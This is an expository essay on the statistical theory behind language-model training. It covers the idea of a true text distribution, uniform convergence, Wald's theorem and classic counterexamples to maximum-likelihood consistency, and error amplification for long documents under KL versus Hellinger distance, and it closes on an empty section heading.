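Kilgarriff (2005) argues in *Language is never, ever, ever, random* that people never choose their words at random, which may make it unreasonable to speak of a true distribution. Koplenig (2019), in *Against statistical significance testing in corpus linguistics*, answers that statistical tests require only that the sample be a random selection from the population. Evert (2006), in *How Random is a Corpus?*, pictures such a selection as taking books at random from the shelves of a gigantic library that holds the whole language. The last stage of pretraining fits this picture well, since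 the developers draw documents from a definite pool with weights they chose themselves.

Koplenig nevertheless rejects the library as a model of a language. Most speech and private writing never reaches any corpus, and nobody knows how large the library's sections are. The British National Corpus, about a tenth of which is speech, gives an estimate of 11.2 passives per 1,000 words of English. The rate is 12.1 in its written part and 4.2 in its spoken part, so if nine tenths of English were speech, the estimate would be about 5.

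An identity from the statistician Xiao-Li Meng, which Höltgen and Williamson (2024), in *Which distribution were you sampled from?*, use, gives the cost of such selection. For a population of N items and a sample of l, the gap between the population average and the sample average of any quantity is, in absolute size,

$$|\rho|\,\sqrt{\frac{N-l}{l}}\;\sigma ,$$

where σ is the quantity's standard deviation in the population and ρ is its correlation with being in the sample. Take ten billion documents, a corpus of ten million of them, and a fixed model whose loss varies between documents with a standard deviation of 1 nat. Under random selection the typical error is 0.0003 nats. If the documents that the model predicts well are slightly more likely to be in the corpus, with a correlation of only 0.005 in size, the error is 0.16 nats. A random sample of 40 documents would do as well.

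Höltgen and Williamson go further and argue that true distributions do not exist in social settings, though they accept them as a useful idealisation for gambling devices. In one of their examples, records of millions of borrowers include only three people with a certain very favourable profile, two of whom defaulted. A "true" default probability of two thirds would change with the next such borrower, and no lender should want to learn it. They instead work with a finite population made up of the data already seen and the data still to come. They prove that, for model classes of limited flexibility, the error rate on the great majority of sufficiently large training sets is close to the error rate on the remaining data.

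Their theorem keeps most of the practical content of learning theory without assuming a true distribution. Consistency is harder to keep, because a sample from a finite population cannot grow without limit. A model that matched a finite pool exactly would also give every sentence outside the pool a probability of zero. *Machine Learning Beyond Statistical Consistency for Hybrid AI* (2026) similarly argues that the ideal corpus, its term for the true population of text, does not determine the probability of a sentence that never occurred. To define a limit, we have to imagine the developers applying the same recipe to ever more text from unchanged sources. This idealisation is reasonable for pages that a crawl happened to miss, but poor for text written years later.

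### Held-out loss and training loss

The law of large numbers applies to a model's average loss only if the model does not depend on the data used to evaluate it. Held-out loss meets this condition because the model is fixed after training and then evaluated on new draws from the same distribution. For the 0.7 model fitted to ten tosses of a fair coin, the average loss on 10,000 new tosses will typically be within 0.004 of its expected value, 0.780.

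The training loss of a fitted model differs from the loss of a model fixed in advance, because the training data helped to choose the fitted model. Suppose there are 1,024 models of ten coin tosses, one for each possible sequence of heads and tails, and each model gives a probability of 0.9 to its own sequence's result at every toss. If the coin is fair, every model has an expected loss of 1.204 nats per toss. A model picked before the tosses has a 1 in 1,024 chance of matching the whole record. The model with the lowest loss after the tosses always matches it, so its average training loss is 0.105 nats per toss, far below the coin's entropy of 0.693. On ten new tosses, its expected loss is again 1.204 nats per toss.

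The law of large numbers holds for each of the 1,024 models separately, but choosing the best performer favors models that did well by chance. Training loss is a reliable way to choose a model only if the averages converge for all candidates at once. In this example, more tosses help only if the number of models does not grow with them.

Keeping held-out data separate from training data takes care. A random split of training blocks can put half of an article in the training set and the other half in the held-out set, and a held-out copy of a training page is effectively training data. A developer who tries many models and keeps the one with the best held-out score is also fitting to the held-out set. *Olmo 3* was fitted in this way to the benchmark tasks that determined its topic weights. Its developers set aside four other benchmarks and did not run the model on them before its release.

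A loss recorded during training can also count as held-out, because the training program computes the loss on each batch of text before using that batch to update the parameters. When a document first appears, the model has not yet trained on it, so the loss is held-out as long as no near-copy came earlier. When the same document is repeated, its loss is a training loss.

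## From each candidate to the best candidate: uniform convergence

If the number of candidates is finite and fixed, picking the best performer recovers the true distribution once the sample is large enough. By the law of large numbers, each wrong candidate has a sample size beyond which its average loss stays above that of the true distribution. Beyond the largest of these sample sizes, the true distribution has the lowest loss. With infinitely many candidates, there may be no largest sample size, so the argument needs premise 4.

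### A class in which some candidate always fits too well

Suppose a source produces numbers spread evenly between 0 and 1, so the true density is 1 throughout. The model class contains this density and a family of striped ones. Each striped density divides the interval into 2^m equal pieces and equals 1.5 on half of them and 0.5 on the rest. The class includes every choice of pieces for every m. This example simplifies one that Le Cam (1990), in *Maximum Likelihood*, adapted from Raghu Raj Bahadur.

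For any fixed striped density, half of the data fall on its chosen pieces in the long run, so its average loss approaches −½ ln 1.5 − ½ ln 0.5, or 0.144 nats, while the true density's loss is 0. But for any sample of distinct numbers, some m is large enough to put each number in its own piece and leave at least as many pieces empty. A striped density that chooses all the occupied pieces then gives every observation a density of 1.5, so its average loss is −0.405. Training therefore picks a striped density at every sample size, and its total variation distance from the truth is always 0.25.

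The law of large numbers holds for every density in this class. What fails is premise 4, or *uniform convergence*, which in symbols is

$$\sup_{q}\;\left|\,-\frac1n\sum_{i=1}^n \ln q(x_i)\;-\;H(p,q)\,\right|\;\to\;0 ,$$

where "sup" means the largest value over the whole class, or the limit that the values approach if none is largest. For the striped class it is at least 0.549 nats at every sample size.

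### Wald's theorem

Wald's 1949 theorem gives conditions under which an infinite class behaves like a finite one. The course notes *Efficient Likelihood Estimation and Related Tests* contain a modern version. Each candidate q_θ has a parameter θ from a set Θ, the truth is the candidate with parameter θ₀, and the observations are independent draws from it. Define the *advantage* of a candidate on an outcome x as

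$$r_\theta(x) = \ln\frac{q_\theta(x)}{p(x)},$$

the amount by which its loss on x is lower than the true distribution's. The expected advantage is −KL(p || q_θ), which by Gibbs' inequality is negative for every wrong distribution. The theorem has four main conditions.

1. **Distinct parameters give distinct distributions.** If θ ≠ θ₀, then q_θ is a different distribution from p.
2. **Compactness.** Whenever a collection of open neighbourhoods covers Θ, finitely many of them already cover it. If θ is a finite list of numbers, this means that Θ is bounded and contains its own edges.
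3. **Continuity.** For every x, the limit superior of q_θ′(x) as θ′ approaches θ is at most q_θ(x). So the candidates very close to θ cannot give x appreciably more probability than θ does.
4. **An integrable bound.** Some function F satisfies r_θ(x) ≤ F(x) for all θ and x, and the expected value of F under the truth is finite.

A further technical condition ensures that the suprema in the proof have well-defined expected values. The maximum-likelihood estimate therefore converges to θ₀ with probability one.

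A coin meets all four conditions. The parameter runs from 0 to 1 with both ends included, the probabilities of heads and tails vary continuously with it, and no candidate's advantage over a fair coin exceeds ln 2.

The proof begins with any small distance ρ and the set B of parameters at least ρ away from θ₀. It shows that the estimate eventually stays outside B.

We replace each candidate θ in B by a small ball around it, and let ψ(x) be the largest advantage on x of any candidate in the ball. As the ball shrinks, condition 3 makes ψ(x) fall to r_θ(x). Condition 4 keeps the expected value of ψ below +∞, so it falls to −KL(p || q_θ), which condition 1 makes negative. The expected value of ψ is therefore negative once the ball is small enough.

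The balls cover B, which is compact because it is Θ with an open neighbourhood removed. So finitely many of the balls, with functions ψ₁, …, ψ_m, cover B.

Each ψ_j is a fixed function, so by the ordinary law of large numbers its sample average approaches its expected value, which is negative. With probability one, there is a sample size beyond which all m averages are negative.

Every θ in B lies in one of the balls, so its average advantage on the sample is at most the average of that ball's ψ_j, which is negative. The maximum-likelihood estimate has an average advantage of at least zero, because the true distribution is one of the candidates and its advantage is zero. The estimate therefore lies outside B, within ρ of θ₀. This holds for every ρ, so the estimate converges to θ₀.

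For a fair coin and ρ = 0.1, the set B contains every θ at or below 0.4 and every θ at or above 0.6. Five intervals cover the upper part.

| Interval of θ | Largest advantage on heads | Largest advantage on tails | Expected value for a fair coin |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.60 to 0.62 | 0.215 | −0.223 | −0.004 |
| 0.62 to 0.65 | 0.262 | −0.274 | −0.006 |
| 0.65 to 0.70 | 0.336 | −0.357 | −0.010 |
| 0.70 to 0.80 | 0.470 | −0.511 | −0.020 |
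| 0.80 to 1.00 | 0.693 | −0.916 | −0.112 |

Five mirror-image intervals cover the lower part, so ten averages control infinitely many candidates. This control is crude because the first row's average is negative only if fewer than 50.9% of the tosses land heads, whereas the estimate stays below 0.6 whenever fewer than 60% do.

The proof needs only that no candidate far from the truth does better on the sample than the truth. This is weaker than full uniform convergence, which fails even for the coin if θ can be anything from 0 to 1. If a fair coin gives 51 heads in 100 tosses, the average and expected losses of model θ differ by 0.01 × |ln(θ/(1 − θ))|, which grows without limit as θ approaches 0 or 1. This growing gap is harmless because such extreme models also have very large losses on the sample. If the losses are continuous in θ and F bounds their absolute size, full uniform convergence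 follows from a theorem that the course notes credit to Le Cam. For the coin, limiting θ to the range from 0.01 to 0.99 is enough.

Wald's conditions are sufficient but strict. *Maximum Likelihood Estimation*, an entry in the Encyclopedia of Statistical Sciences (2006), says that typical examples often violate both the compactness condition and the integrable bound. A bell curve with unknown centre and width violates both, since a narrow enough curve centred on x gives x an arbitrarily high density, yet its maximum-likelihood estimates still converge. The theorem also assumes a fixed class, so it does not cover problems such as Jerzy Neyman and Elizabeth Scott's, in which every new observation adds a new parameter.

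### Two estimates that converge to the wrong place

Bahadur published counterexamples to consistency in 1958, and Le Cam retells one in a more transparent form. All the candidates are densities on the interval from 0 to 1. Each has a density of ½ almost everywhere, which accounts for half of its probability. Candidate k places the other half on a short interval I_k, where its density rises to

$$h(x) = e^{1/x^2}.$$

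I₁ ends at 1, I₂ lies immediately to its left, and so on towards 0. Each interval is just wide enough that the extra density, h(x) − ½, integrates to the missing ½. The area under h is infinite, so there is always room for another interval, and together they fill the whole range down to 0. I₁ starts at about 0.83, and the millionth interval is near 0.235.

Suppose candidate 1 is true. Its density near 0 is ½, so the smallest of 100 observations is typically about 0.014. The candidate whose interval contains this observation gives it a density of exp(1/0.014²) and gives every other observation a density of at least ½. Compared with a flat density of ½, this candidate reduces the total loss by at least about 5,000 nats, or 50 per observation. The true candidate reduces it by at most 2.2 nats per observation.

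More data makes the problem worse. The smallest observation shrinks in proportion to 1/n, so the gain from fitting it grows in proportion to n², or n per observation, while the gain per observation from any fixed candidate stays bounded. The estimated k therefore goes to infinity, whatever the true k is. The fitted distribution is always at a total variation distance of ½ from the true one, because the two place half of their probability in different intervals. *Examples of inconsistency of maximum likelihood estimates* (Bahadur, 1958) notes that in earlier published failures of maximum likelihood, the estimated distribution did converge to the true one whenever it existed.

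This class is not compact, because k has no upper limit. Adding one more candidate makes it compact: the limit of the others, which has a density of ½ everywhere and half of its probability at the single point 0. The integrable bound still fails, because near 0 the largest advantage of any candidate grows like 1/x², so its expected value is infinite.

In 1982 Thomas Ferguson published an example with a compact parameter set and continuous densities from the start. The data lie between −1 and 1, and θ runs from 0 to 1. With probability θ an observation comes from the uniform distribution, and with probability 1 − θ from a triangular peak centred at θ, so the density is

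$$q_\theta(x) = \frac{\theta}{2} + \frac{1-\theta}{\delta(\theta)}\left(1 - \frac{|x-\theta|}{\delta(\theta)}\right)^{+},$$

where the superscript plus means that negative values count as zero. The half-width of the peak, δ(θ), is 1 at θ = 0 and shrinks very quickly as θ approaches 1. The choice δ(θ) = (1 − θ) exp(1 − (1 − θ)⁻⁴) is fast enough.

If θ is 0, the true density is a triangle over the whole range, and the largest of 100 observations is typically about 0.88. A candidate with its peak there reduces the total loss by about 5,000 nats and still gives every other observation a density of at least 0.44. As the sample grows, the largest observation moves towards 1, and the gain from putting a peak on it grows faster than n. Candidates with θ below 0.99, or any other fixed limit under 1, have bounded densities, so their likelihood eventually falls below that of a candidate with its peak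 at the largest observation. The estimate of θ therefore converges to 1, which gives the uniform distribution, even if the data come from the triangle. The total variation distance between the two distributions is 0.25.

In Ferguson's example, only the integrable bound fails. When the bound holds, the largest of F(x₁), …, F(xₙ) becomes negligible compared with n, so no single observation can outweigh all the rest. In both examples, one extreme observation outweighs the rest, even though every sample has a finite maximum likelihood.

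Maximum likelihood can still fail when the densities are smooth in θ. Le Cam blends neighbouring candidates of Bahadur's example so that θ varies continuously and the densities are infinitely differentiable in it. The blended family satisfies the conditions of Harald Cramér's well-known consistency theorem, but the estimate still goes to infinity. According to the encyclopedia entry, this is possible because Cramér's theorem guarantees only that the likelihood has a local peak close to the truth, and the highest peak may be somewhere else.

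Adding noise prevents this failure. Le Cam's observations are numbers between 0 and 1. He adds an independent random error with a standard deviation of 1,000 to each one, then fits candidates blurred by the same error distribution. The blurring removes the spikes, so Wald's conditions hold and the estimate becomes consistent. *A Universally Consistent Modification of Maximum Likelihood* (Seo and Lindsay, 2013) describes the same paradoxical benefit of noise in several models where maximum likelihood fails. It uses this to develop doubly-smoothed maximum likelihood, a method that adds measurement error without introducing bias.

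### Data stored on a computer

Computers store data as finite strings of symbols, so the possible outcomes can be listed. A consistency theorem with far weaker conditions applies to such data. Seo and Lindsay (2013) proved it in *Nearly universal consistency of maximum likelihood in discrete models*. Nguyen (2017), in *Near Universal Consistency of the Maximum Pseudolikelihood Estimator for Discrete Models*, states their condition as an entropy criterion and extends the result to related methods.

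Suppose there are countably many outcomes, the observations are independent draws from p, the entropy H(p) is finite, and the model class contains p. Then, with probability one, the maximum-likelihood fit q̂ converges to p in total variation as the sample grows. The class needs no other structure, such as parameters, compactness or continuity.

Nguyen's proof works with convergent subsequences of the fitted models. A shorter one uses the empirical distribution p̂ as a stepping stone between q̂ and p. Since p was available to the training procedure, the fitted model's average loss on the sample is no higher than that of p:

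$$-\sum_x \hat p(x)\ln\hat q(x)\;\le\;-\sum_x \hat p(x)\ln p(x).$$

Subtracting the entropy of p̂ from both sides gives

$$\mathrm{KL}(\hat p\,\|\,\hat q)\;\le\;\mathrm{KL}(\hat p\,\|\,p).$$

The right side equals the true distribution's average loss on the sample minus H(p̂), so it does not depend on the model class. By the law of large numbers, this average loss approaches H(p), which is finite. We still need to show that H(p̂) does not end up below H(p).

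Every term −p(x) ln p(x) in the entropy is zero or positive. So for any small ε there is a finite set A of outcomes whose terms add up to at least H(p) − ε. The observed frequencies of these finitely many outcomes approach their true probabilities, so

$$H(\hat p)\;\ge\;-\sum_{x\in A}\hat p(x)\ln\hat p(x)\;\to\;-\sum_{x\in A}p(x)\ln p(x)\;\ge\;H(p)-\varepsilon .$$

So KL(p̂ || p) is at most ε in the limit. Since ε can be arbitrarily small and KL divergence is never negative, KL(p̂ || p) approaches zero.

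By Pinsker's inequality, p̂ is then close to both p and q̂. Total variation distances obey the triangle inequality, so

$$\mathrm{TV}(p,\hat q)\;\le\;\mathrm{TV}(p,\hat p)+\mathrm{TV}(\hat p,\hat q)\;\le\;\sqrt{2\,\mathrm{KL}(\hat p\,\|\,p)}\;\to\;0 ,$$

which completes the proof.

The proof does not use uniform convergence over the class. A flexible class can still fit the sample closely, but with discrete data the empirical distribution approaches the true one as the sample grows. The theorem does not cover the striped densities because their data are continuous. A sample of real numbers never repeats a value, so its empirical distribution stays at a total variation distance of 1 from any density.

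The training procedure does not have to find the exact maximiser. If its average training loss is at most ε above that of the true distribution, then KL(p̂ || q̂) is at most KL(p̂ || p) + ε, and in the limit the total variation distance between q̂ and p is at most √(ε/2). For example, an excess training loss of 0.02 nats per outcome gives a distance of at most 0.1. This result is about the distribution, and Nguyen points out that convergence of the parameters requires extra conditions.

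Finite entropy is a mild requirement. No single term −y ln y exceeds 1/e, so any distribution over finitely many outcomes has finite entropy, as Nguyen notes. A distribution over documents of unlimited length also has finite entropy if the average length is finite, because with V possible tokens its entropy is at most the entropy of the length plus the average length times ln V, and both are finite.

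### Where the entropy is infinite

Bahadur's example has a discrete version, in which the data consist only of the interval I_k that each observation falls in. Le Cam shows that the estimate still goes to infinity, so by the theorem this version must have infinite entropy, which a direct calculation confirms.

Let I_k run from a_k to a_{k−1}, with width w_k, so that a₀ = 1. If candidate j is true, every outcome k other than j has probability w_k/2. On I_k the function h is at least h(a_{k−1}), and the extra density has a total of ½, so w_k (h(a_{k−1}) − ½) ≤ ½. Since h is always above 1, it follows that

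$$w_k\;\le\;\frac{1}{h(a_{k-1})}\;=\;e^{-1/a_{k-1}^2}.$$

The true distribution's loss on outcome k is therefore at least 1/a²_{k−1}, and outcome k contributes at least w_k/(2a²_{k−1}) to the entropy. The inequality also implies that w_k is at most 0.37 a_{k−1}, so a_k is at least 0.63 a_{k−1}. Then

$$\frac{w_k}{a_{k-1}^2}\;\ge\;0.63\,\frac{a_{k-1}-a_k}{a_k\,a_{k-1}}\;=\;0.63\left(\frac{1}{a_k}-\frac{1}{a_{k-1}}\right).$$

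The right-hand sides for the first K outcomes sum to 0.63(1/a_K − 1), which grows without limit because a_K approaches 0. Leaving out outcome j does not change this, so the entropy is infinite.

Maximum likelihood can fail when the entropy is infinite, but it doesn't always. If the class contains every distribution over the outcomes, the maximum-likelihood fit is the empirical distribution, which approaches the truth in total variation even when the entropy is infinite. Le Cam uses this fact to identify the true distribution in Bahadur's example. He fits the unrestricted class first and then picks the candidate nearest to that fit. With probability one, this is the correct candidate in all sufficiently large samples. The observations therefore contain enough information to identify the truth, but maximum likelihood over Bahadur's smaller class fails to find it.

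*Maximum a posteriori* estimation, a Bayesian method, also finds the true candidate. It multiplies each candidate's likelihood by a prior probability fixed before the data arrive, and picks the candidate with the largest product. In the discrete example, candidate k fits a single observation of outcome k better than the other candidates do by about ln(1/w_k) nats. A prior that decreases with k gives candidate k a probability of at most 1/k, a penalty of at least ln k nats. For the millionth candidate, the gain is about 18.8 nats and the penalty is at least 13.8, so the net gain is at most about 5 nats. The true candidate's advantage on the other observations soon outweighs this because it grows in proportion to n.

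Brand and Hendrey (2019), in *A taxonomy of estimator consistency on discrete estimation problems*, study problems in which the parameters and observations can both be listed and the observations need not be independent. They prove that no method is consistent on all such problems, but that maximum a posteriori estimation is consistent on every problem where any method is. Maximum likelihood is guaranteed to be consistent only on a smaller class.

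### No useful rate, and no limit on the KL divergence

The theorem for discrete data gives no sample size at which the fit becomes good. Suppose a corpus has a billion documents, all different, from a source with an entropy of 1,000 nats per document. The empirical distribution then has an entropy of ln 10⁹, or 20.7 nats, and KL(p̂ || p) is about 979. The bound on the total variation distance is √(2 × 979), or about 44, which is uninformative because that distance cannot exceed 1.

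The weak bound reflects a real possibility, as the striped example shows when its evenly spread numbers are stored in 32 bits. There are then finitely many possible values, about 4.3 billion and all equally likely, so the theorem applies and training must eventually recover the true distribution. But as long as the sample has no more than 2.1 billion observations, some striped density is high at every observed value, and training picks it. Its total variation distance from the true distribution is 0.25 after two billion observations, the same as after ten. The true distribution starts to have the lowest training loss only after about nine observations per possible value, or some 39 billion in all.

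The theorem also does not make KL(p || q̂) finite. Suppose we toss a fair coin until it lands heads and record the number of tosses, which is k with probability 2⁻ᵏ. This distribution p has an entropy of 1.386 nats. If the model class contains every distribution over the whole numbers, the fitted model q̂ is the empirical distribution. After 1,000 recordings, its total variation distance from p is typically about 0.03. But at every sample size, q̂ gives zero probability to all numbers above the largest one recorded, so KL(p || q̂) is infinite.

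## When no candidate equals the true distribution

The consistency theorems so far assume that the true distribution is one of the candidates (premise 5). Few people who fit models believe this about their own candidates. For example, a bell curve fitted to human heights gives some probability to negative heights. When the class of candidates is misspecified, meaning it doesn't contain the true distribution, maximum likelihood usually still converges to one particular candidate, which may or may not be useful.

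### The candidate closest in KL divergence

The law of large numbers applies to each candidate whether or not the class contains the truth, so the average log loss of q_θ still approaches H(p) + KL(p || q_θ). Only the second term depends on the candidate, and in the limit the lowest loss belongs to the one with

$$\theta^* = \arg\min_{\theta}\;\mathrm{KL}(p\,\|\,q_\theta).$$

Peter Huber gave general conditions for convergence to θ\* in 1967, and Halbert White developed the theory in a 1982 article on misspecified models. Stanford's *MLE under model misspecification* (2016) calls the limit the "KL-projection" of the truth onto the class. Econometricians, including Hansen (2019), call θ\* the pseudo-true value and the method quasi-maximum likelihood.

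Wald's proof extends to this case if a candidate's advantage is measured against the best candidate, q_θ\*, instead of the true distribution. The advantage becomes ln(q_θ(x)/q_θ\*(x)), and its expected value is KL(p || q_θ\*) − KL(p || q_θ). This is negative for every other candidate if the minimum divergence is finite and only q_θ\* attains it. Wald's other conditions and the covering argument carry over. For example, if the true coin is fair and every candidate has a heads probability of at least 0.6, the estimate converges to 0.6, where the divergence from the true distribution is 0.020 nats.

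If several candidates are equally close to the true distribution, the estimate may never settle on one. Suppose the only candidates are coins with heads probabilities 0.4 and 0.6, and the true coin is fair, so both are equally far from it. Training picks 0.6 when heads outnumber tails and 0.4 when tails outnumber heads, and in an endless run of fair tosses the majority switches infinitely often. Cosma Shalizi notes in a review of White's later monograph that consistency can fail even when it means only convergence to the best approximation.

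### One bell curve for two humps

Suppose half the data come from a normal distribution centred at −3 and half from one centred at 3, each with variance 1. The class contains every single normal distribution. A normal with mean μ and variance v has the expected loss

$$\tfrac12\ln(2\pi v)+\frac{\mathbb{E}(x-\mu)^2}{2v},$$

which is lowest when μ and v equal the mean and variance of the data. The mean is 0. The variance is 10, of which 1 comes from the spread within each hump and 9 from the distance of the humps from the centre.

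| | True distribution | Best single normal |
|---|---|---|
| Mean | 0 | 0 |
| Variance | 10 | 10 |
| Density at 0 | 0.004 | 0.126 |
| Density at 3 | 0.199 | 0.080 |
| Probability of a value between −1 and 1 | 2.3% | 24.8% |
| Probability of a value beyond ±6 | 0.13% | 5.8% |

The fitted curve peaks at 0, in the trough between the humps, where its density is 28 times the true density. Its KL divergence is 0.46 nats. A normal that matches the right-hand hump exactly has a divergence of 8.3 nats, because half the data lie about six standard deviations from its centre. If the arguments of the divergence were reversed, the normal matching one hump would do better than the fitted curve, at 0.69 nats against 0.94.

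Whether the broad curve is a good fit depends on what it is used for. It is the best choice in the class for compressing the data, since KL divergence is the extra code length. It also has the right mean and variance, so it gives a good approximation to the distribution of a sum of many independent draws. But a quarter of the values it generates fall in a range that holds only one in 44 of the real ones, and it predicts values beyond ±6 about 43 times as often as they occur.

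A wrong model can therefore estimate some features of the truth correctly. Monfort, Trognon and Gourieroux (1984) proved in *Pseudo Maximum Likelihood Methods* that the fitted mean approaches the true mean, whatever the data's real distribution, if and only if the chosen family is of a type called linear exponential. The Poisson distribution for counts is one such family. Its expected loss is λ − m ln λ plus a constant, where m is the true mean, so the fitted λ approaches m. The two-sided exponential distribution, with density proportional to e^(−|x−μ|), does not belong to such a family, and its fitted centre approaches the median of the data. If the data come from a one-sided exponential distribution with mean 1, the fitted centre approaches 0.693, which would mislead anyone who reads it as a mean.

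The usual margins of error also stop being valid. White's abstract warns that the standard tests are invalid under misspecification, and Stanford's notes derive a replacement, the *sandwich* formula. For a single parameter, the variance of the estimate is approximately

$$\frac{1}{n}\cdot\frac{\mathrm{Var}\,[z(x,\theta^*)]}{\big(\mathbb{E}\,[z'(x,\theta^*)]\big)^2},$$

where z is the slope of the log-likelihood of one observation in θ, and z′ is the slope of z. If the model is correct, Var[z] equals −E[z′] and the formula reduces to the textbook one. In the two-hump example, the textbook formula gives the fitted variance a standard error of 0.45 after 1,000 observations, and the sandwich formula gives 0.19, which is right. The mistake can also go the other way. When an exponential distribution is fitted to data whose standard deviation is twice their mean, the real error is twice what the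 textbook formula gives.

### Long sequences and a bounded distance

For language models, the gap between "closest in KL" and "most useful" can widen with the length of the text. Research on this question measures error by the *squared Hellinger distance*,

$$h^2(p,q)=\sum_x\Big(\sqrt{p(x)}-\sqrt{q(x)}\Big)^2 ,$$

which lies between 0 and 2. Total variation distance is never larger than h, so a small h² over whole documents means that the model generates any type of document at close to the true rate. The letter H, without brackets, will stand for the length of a document in tokens.

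Rare failures can affect the KL divergence much more than the squared Hellinger distance. Suppose a model is completely wrong about a share ϱ of documents, each H tokens long. These documents add at most 2ϱ to the squared Hellinger distance, because each document's contribution is capped however wrong the model is. But they can add a multiple of ϱH to the KL divergence, because the log loss sums over all H tokens.

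Rohatgi, Block and colleagues (2025), in *Computational-Statistical Tradeoffs at the Next-Token Prediction Barrier*, turn this into a counterexample with two candidates. In a version with specific numbers, a source answers each prompt with 1,000 tokens. The answer is all a's, except after prompt Y, which makes up 1 in 10,000 prompts and gets all b's. Model 1 is right except after Y, where it gives each b a probability of 0.1. Model 2 is right except after prompt X, which makes up 23% of prompts. After X, its first token is an a with probability 0.8 and a b otherwise.

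| | Model 1 | Model 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Extra expected log loss per document, in nats | 0.230 | 0.051 |
| Share of generated answers that are wrong | 0.01% | 4.6% |
| Squared Hellinger distance from the truth | 0.0002 | 0.049 |

With enough data, maximum likelihood picks model 2, whose squared Hellinger distance from the true distribution is about 240 times that of model 1. More data makes this choice more certain. In the general construction, the ratio between the two distances grows in proportion to H ln W, where W is the largest ratio between the true probability of a token and a candidate's. Rohatgi and colleagues also prove that, apart from a term that depends on the chance of an unlucky sample, log loss never does worse than a factor of this order.

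The paper also shows that changing the training objective does not always avoid the factor. Consider methods that build the model one position at a time, choosing the predictor for each position without looking ahead. When each position has its own separate set of candidate predictors, any such method can multiply the best achievable squared Hellinger error by a factor proportional to H, even with exact knowledge of the true distribution. As the paper acknowledges, the errors in this construction are tiny. The best achievable error is 2^(−H), about 10⁻³⁰ for a hundred tokens, and a hundred times that is still negligible. The two-model example has errors of a realistic size, but it is a result about log loss only.

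A method that compares whole documents can avoid the factor. Yannick Baraud and Lucien Birgé's *ρ-estimator* compares each pair of candidates on each document through a function of their likelihood ratio that always lies between −1 and 1. In the two-model example, model 1's failure after prompt Y then counts as 1 instead of 2,303 nats. Model 2's smaller but far more frequent error outweighs it, so the ρ-estimator picks model 1. The estimator's squared Hellinger error is at most a constant times the best achievable one, plus a term that shrinks with more data. However, the method is impractical for a large class because it has to find, for every candidate, the rival that beats it most clearly.

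### A single parameter pulled the wrong way

*Square-Root Error Amplification in Proper Autoregressive Learning* (Jiang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) gives an even simpler example, with one parameter θ between 0 and 1. Each document is a context followed by H tokens, each 0 or 1.

In the common context, which has probability 1 − 1/H, the true tokens are fair coin tosses. The model gives a 1 the log-odds θ/√H, so it matches the true distribution exactly at θ = 0. In the rare context, which has probability 1/H, every true token is a 1. The model gives a 1 the log-odds θ, so it gets closer to the true distribution as θ increases but never matches it.

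At θ = 0 the model is wrong only in the rare context, so its squared Hellinger distance is at most 2/H. We can find where training ends up from the slope of the expected log loss with respect to θ. We write σ(t) = 1/(1 + e^(−t)) for the probability with log-odds t.

1. The common context adds √H (σ(θ/√H) − ½) to the slope, slightly reduced by the factor 1 − 1/H. The function σ never rises faster than ¼ per unit, so this is at most θ/4, and hence at most 0.25.
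2. The rare context adds σ(θ) − 1. Its probability of 1/H and its H tokens cancel, so its pull does not weaken as documents get longer. The pull is at least 1/(1 + e), or 0.269, for every θ up to 1.
3. The total slope is therefore negative over the whole range, and the expected loss is lowest at θ = 1.

At θ = 1 the model is slightly biased on every token of the common context. With H = 10,000 tokens, the probability of a 1 is 0.5025, so a document contains 5,025 ones on average instead of 5,000. The standard deviation of that count is 50, so the shift is half a standard deviation, as it is for any large H.

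| Tokens per document | Squared Hellinger distance at θ = 0 | At θ = 1, where training ends | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 0.02 | 0.081 | 4 |
| 10,000 | 0.0002 | 0.062 | about 310 |
| 1,000,000 | 0.000002 | 0.062 | about 31,000 |

The conflict arises because both contexts share θ, and giving each context its own parameter would remove it. Sampling error and poor optimisation do not contribute, because the data here are unlimited and the loss is a convex function of one variable.

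Jiang and colleagues also show how far an efficient method can reduce this error. They consider models that predict binary tokens from d parameters and fixed features of the text, with the parameters and features both bounded. Their method gives less weight to the few documents with unusually large gradients, but keeps a small share τ of the ordinary gradient because the optimisation needs its curvature. If α measures how much of the true probability the best candidate badly underestimates, the error includes a term of about α/τ, which grows as τ shrinks, and one of about τHα, which grows with τ. The two terms are equal at τ = 1/√H, where each is √H α. This gives a factor of order √H, or d if that is smaller, multiplying α instead of H. In the one-parameter example d is 1, so the method's error returns to order 1/H, plus a term that more data can make as small as desired.

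They prove a matching limit, assuming that some problems in NP, the set of problems whose solutions are easy to check, have no efficient randomised algorithm, as nearly all computer scientists believe. Under this assumption, no efficient method that must return a model from the class can guarantee a factor of smaller order than √H for every d. The proof encodes a hard graph-labelling problem in the shared parameters, so that a good fit exists if the graph has a consistent labelling. A method with a better factor would then solve the labelling problem. The result does not cover methods that may return a model outside the class. Rohatgi and colleagues' hardness result covers those, but it excludes only factors that grow more slowly than any power of the length or the number of parameters.

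### Why KL divergence gives a different answer

Xu, Yuan and Zhan (2026), in *Autoregressive Learning in Joint KL*, reply that the growing factor comes from the choice of distance. They measure both the fitted model and the best candidate by the KL divergence over whole documents, and assume a limit on how far any candidate can underestimate a token's probability. Maximum likelihood then comes within a factor of 1 + ε of the best achievable divergence, for any ε > 0 and any document length H, plus an estimation error proportional to H/n, where n is the number of documents. Xu and colleagues prove that, in general, no method choosing from the class can avoid this dependence on length. They prefer it to a factor that grows with length, because more data can reduce the estimation error but not the factor.

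Both results hold in the example of Jiang and colleagues. For long documents, the KL divergence is 0.693 nats at θ = 0, all of it from the rare context. At θ = 1 it is 0.438, with 0.313 from the rare context and 0.125 from the common one. Training therefore finds the best candidate in KL divergence, and the factor is exactly 1, but that candidate is a poor one in squared Hellinger distance.

This happens because squared Hellinger distances have no exact counterpart to the chain rule, which makes per-token KL divergences add up to the divergence of the whole document. At θ = 0, the per-token distances sum to 0.586, because the rare context counts once for each of its H tokens. The document distributions are only 2/H apart, because a wrong document counts once. Xu and colleagues use an inequality in which the sum of the per-token distances can be as much as H times the document distance, which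 can introduce the factor of H.

I think the reply is correct about the training objective but of little use to someone who wants to generate documents. A factor close to 1 is valuable only if the best divergence is small, and here it is 0.438 nats for documents of any length. Pinsker's inequality then guarantees only that the model's probability for an event is within 0.47 of the true one, even though another model in the class, θ = 0, is off by at most 1/H. For compressing the documents, θ = 1 is still the right choice, because it saves a quarter of a nat per document over θ = 0. For realistic text, the best divergence over a whole document will usually grow with its length, which weakens the guarantee further.

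### Exposure bias is a separate problem

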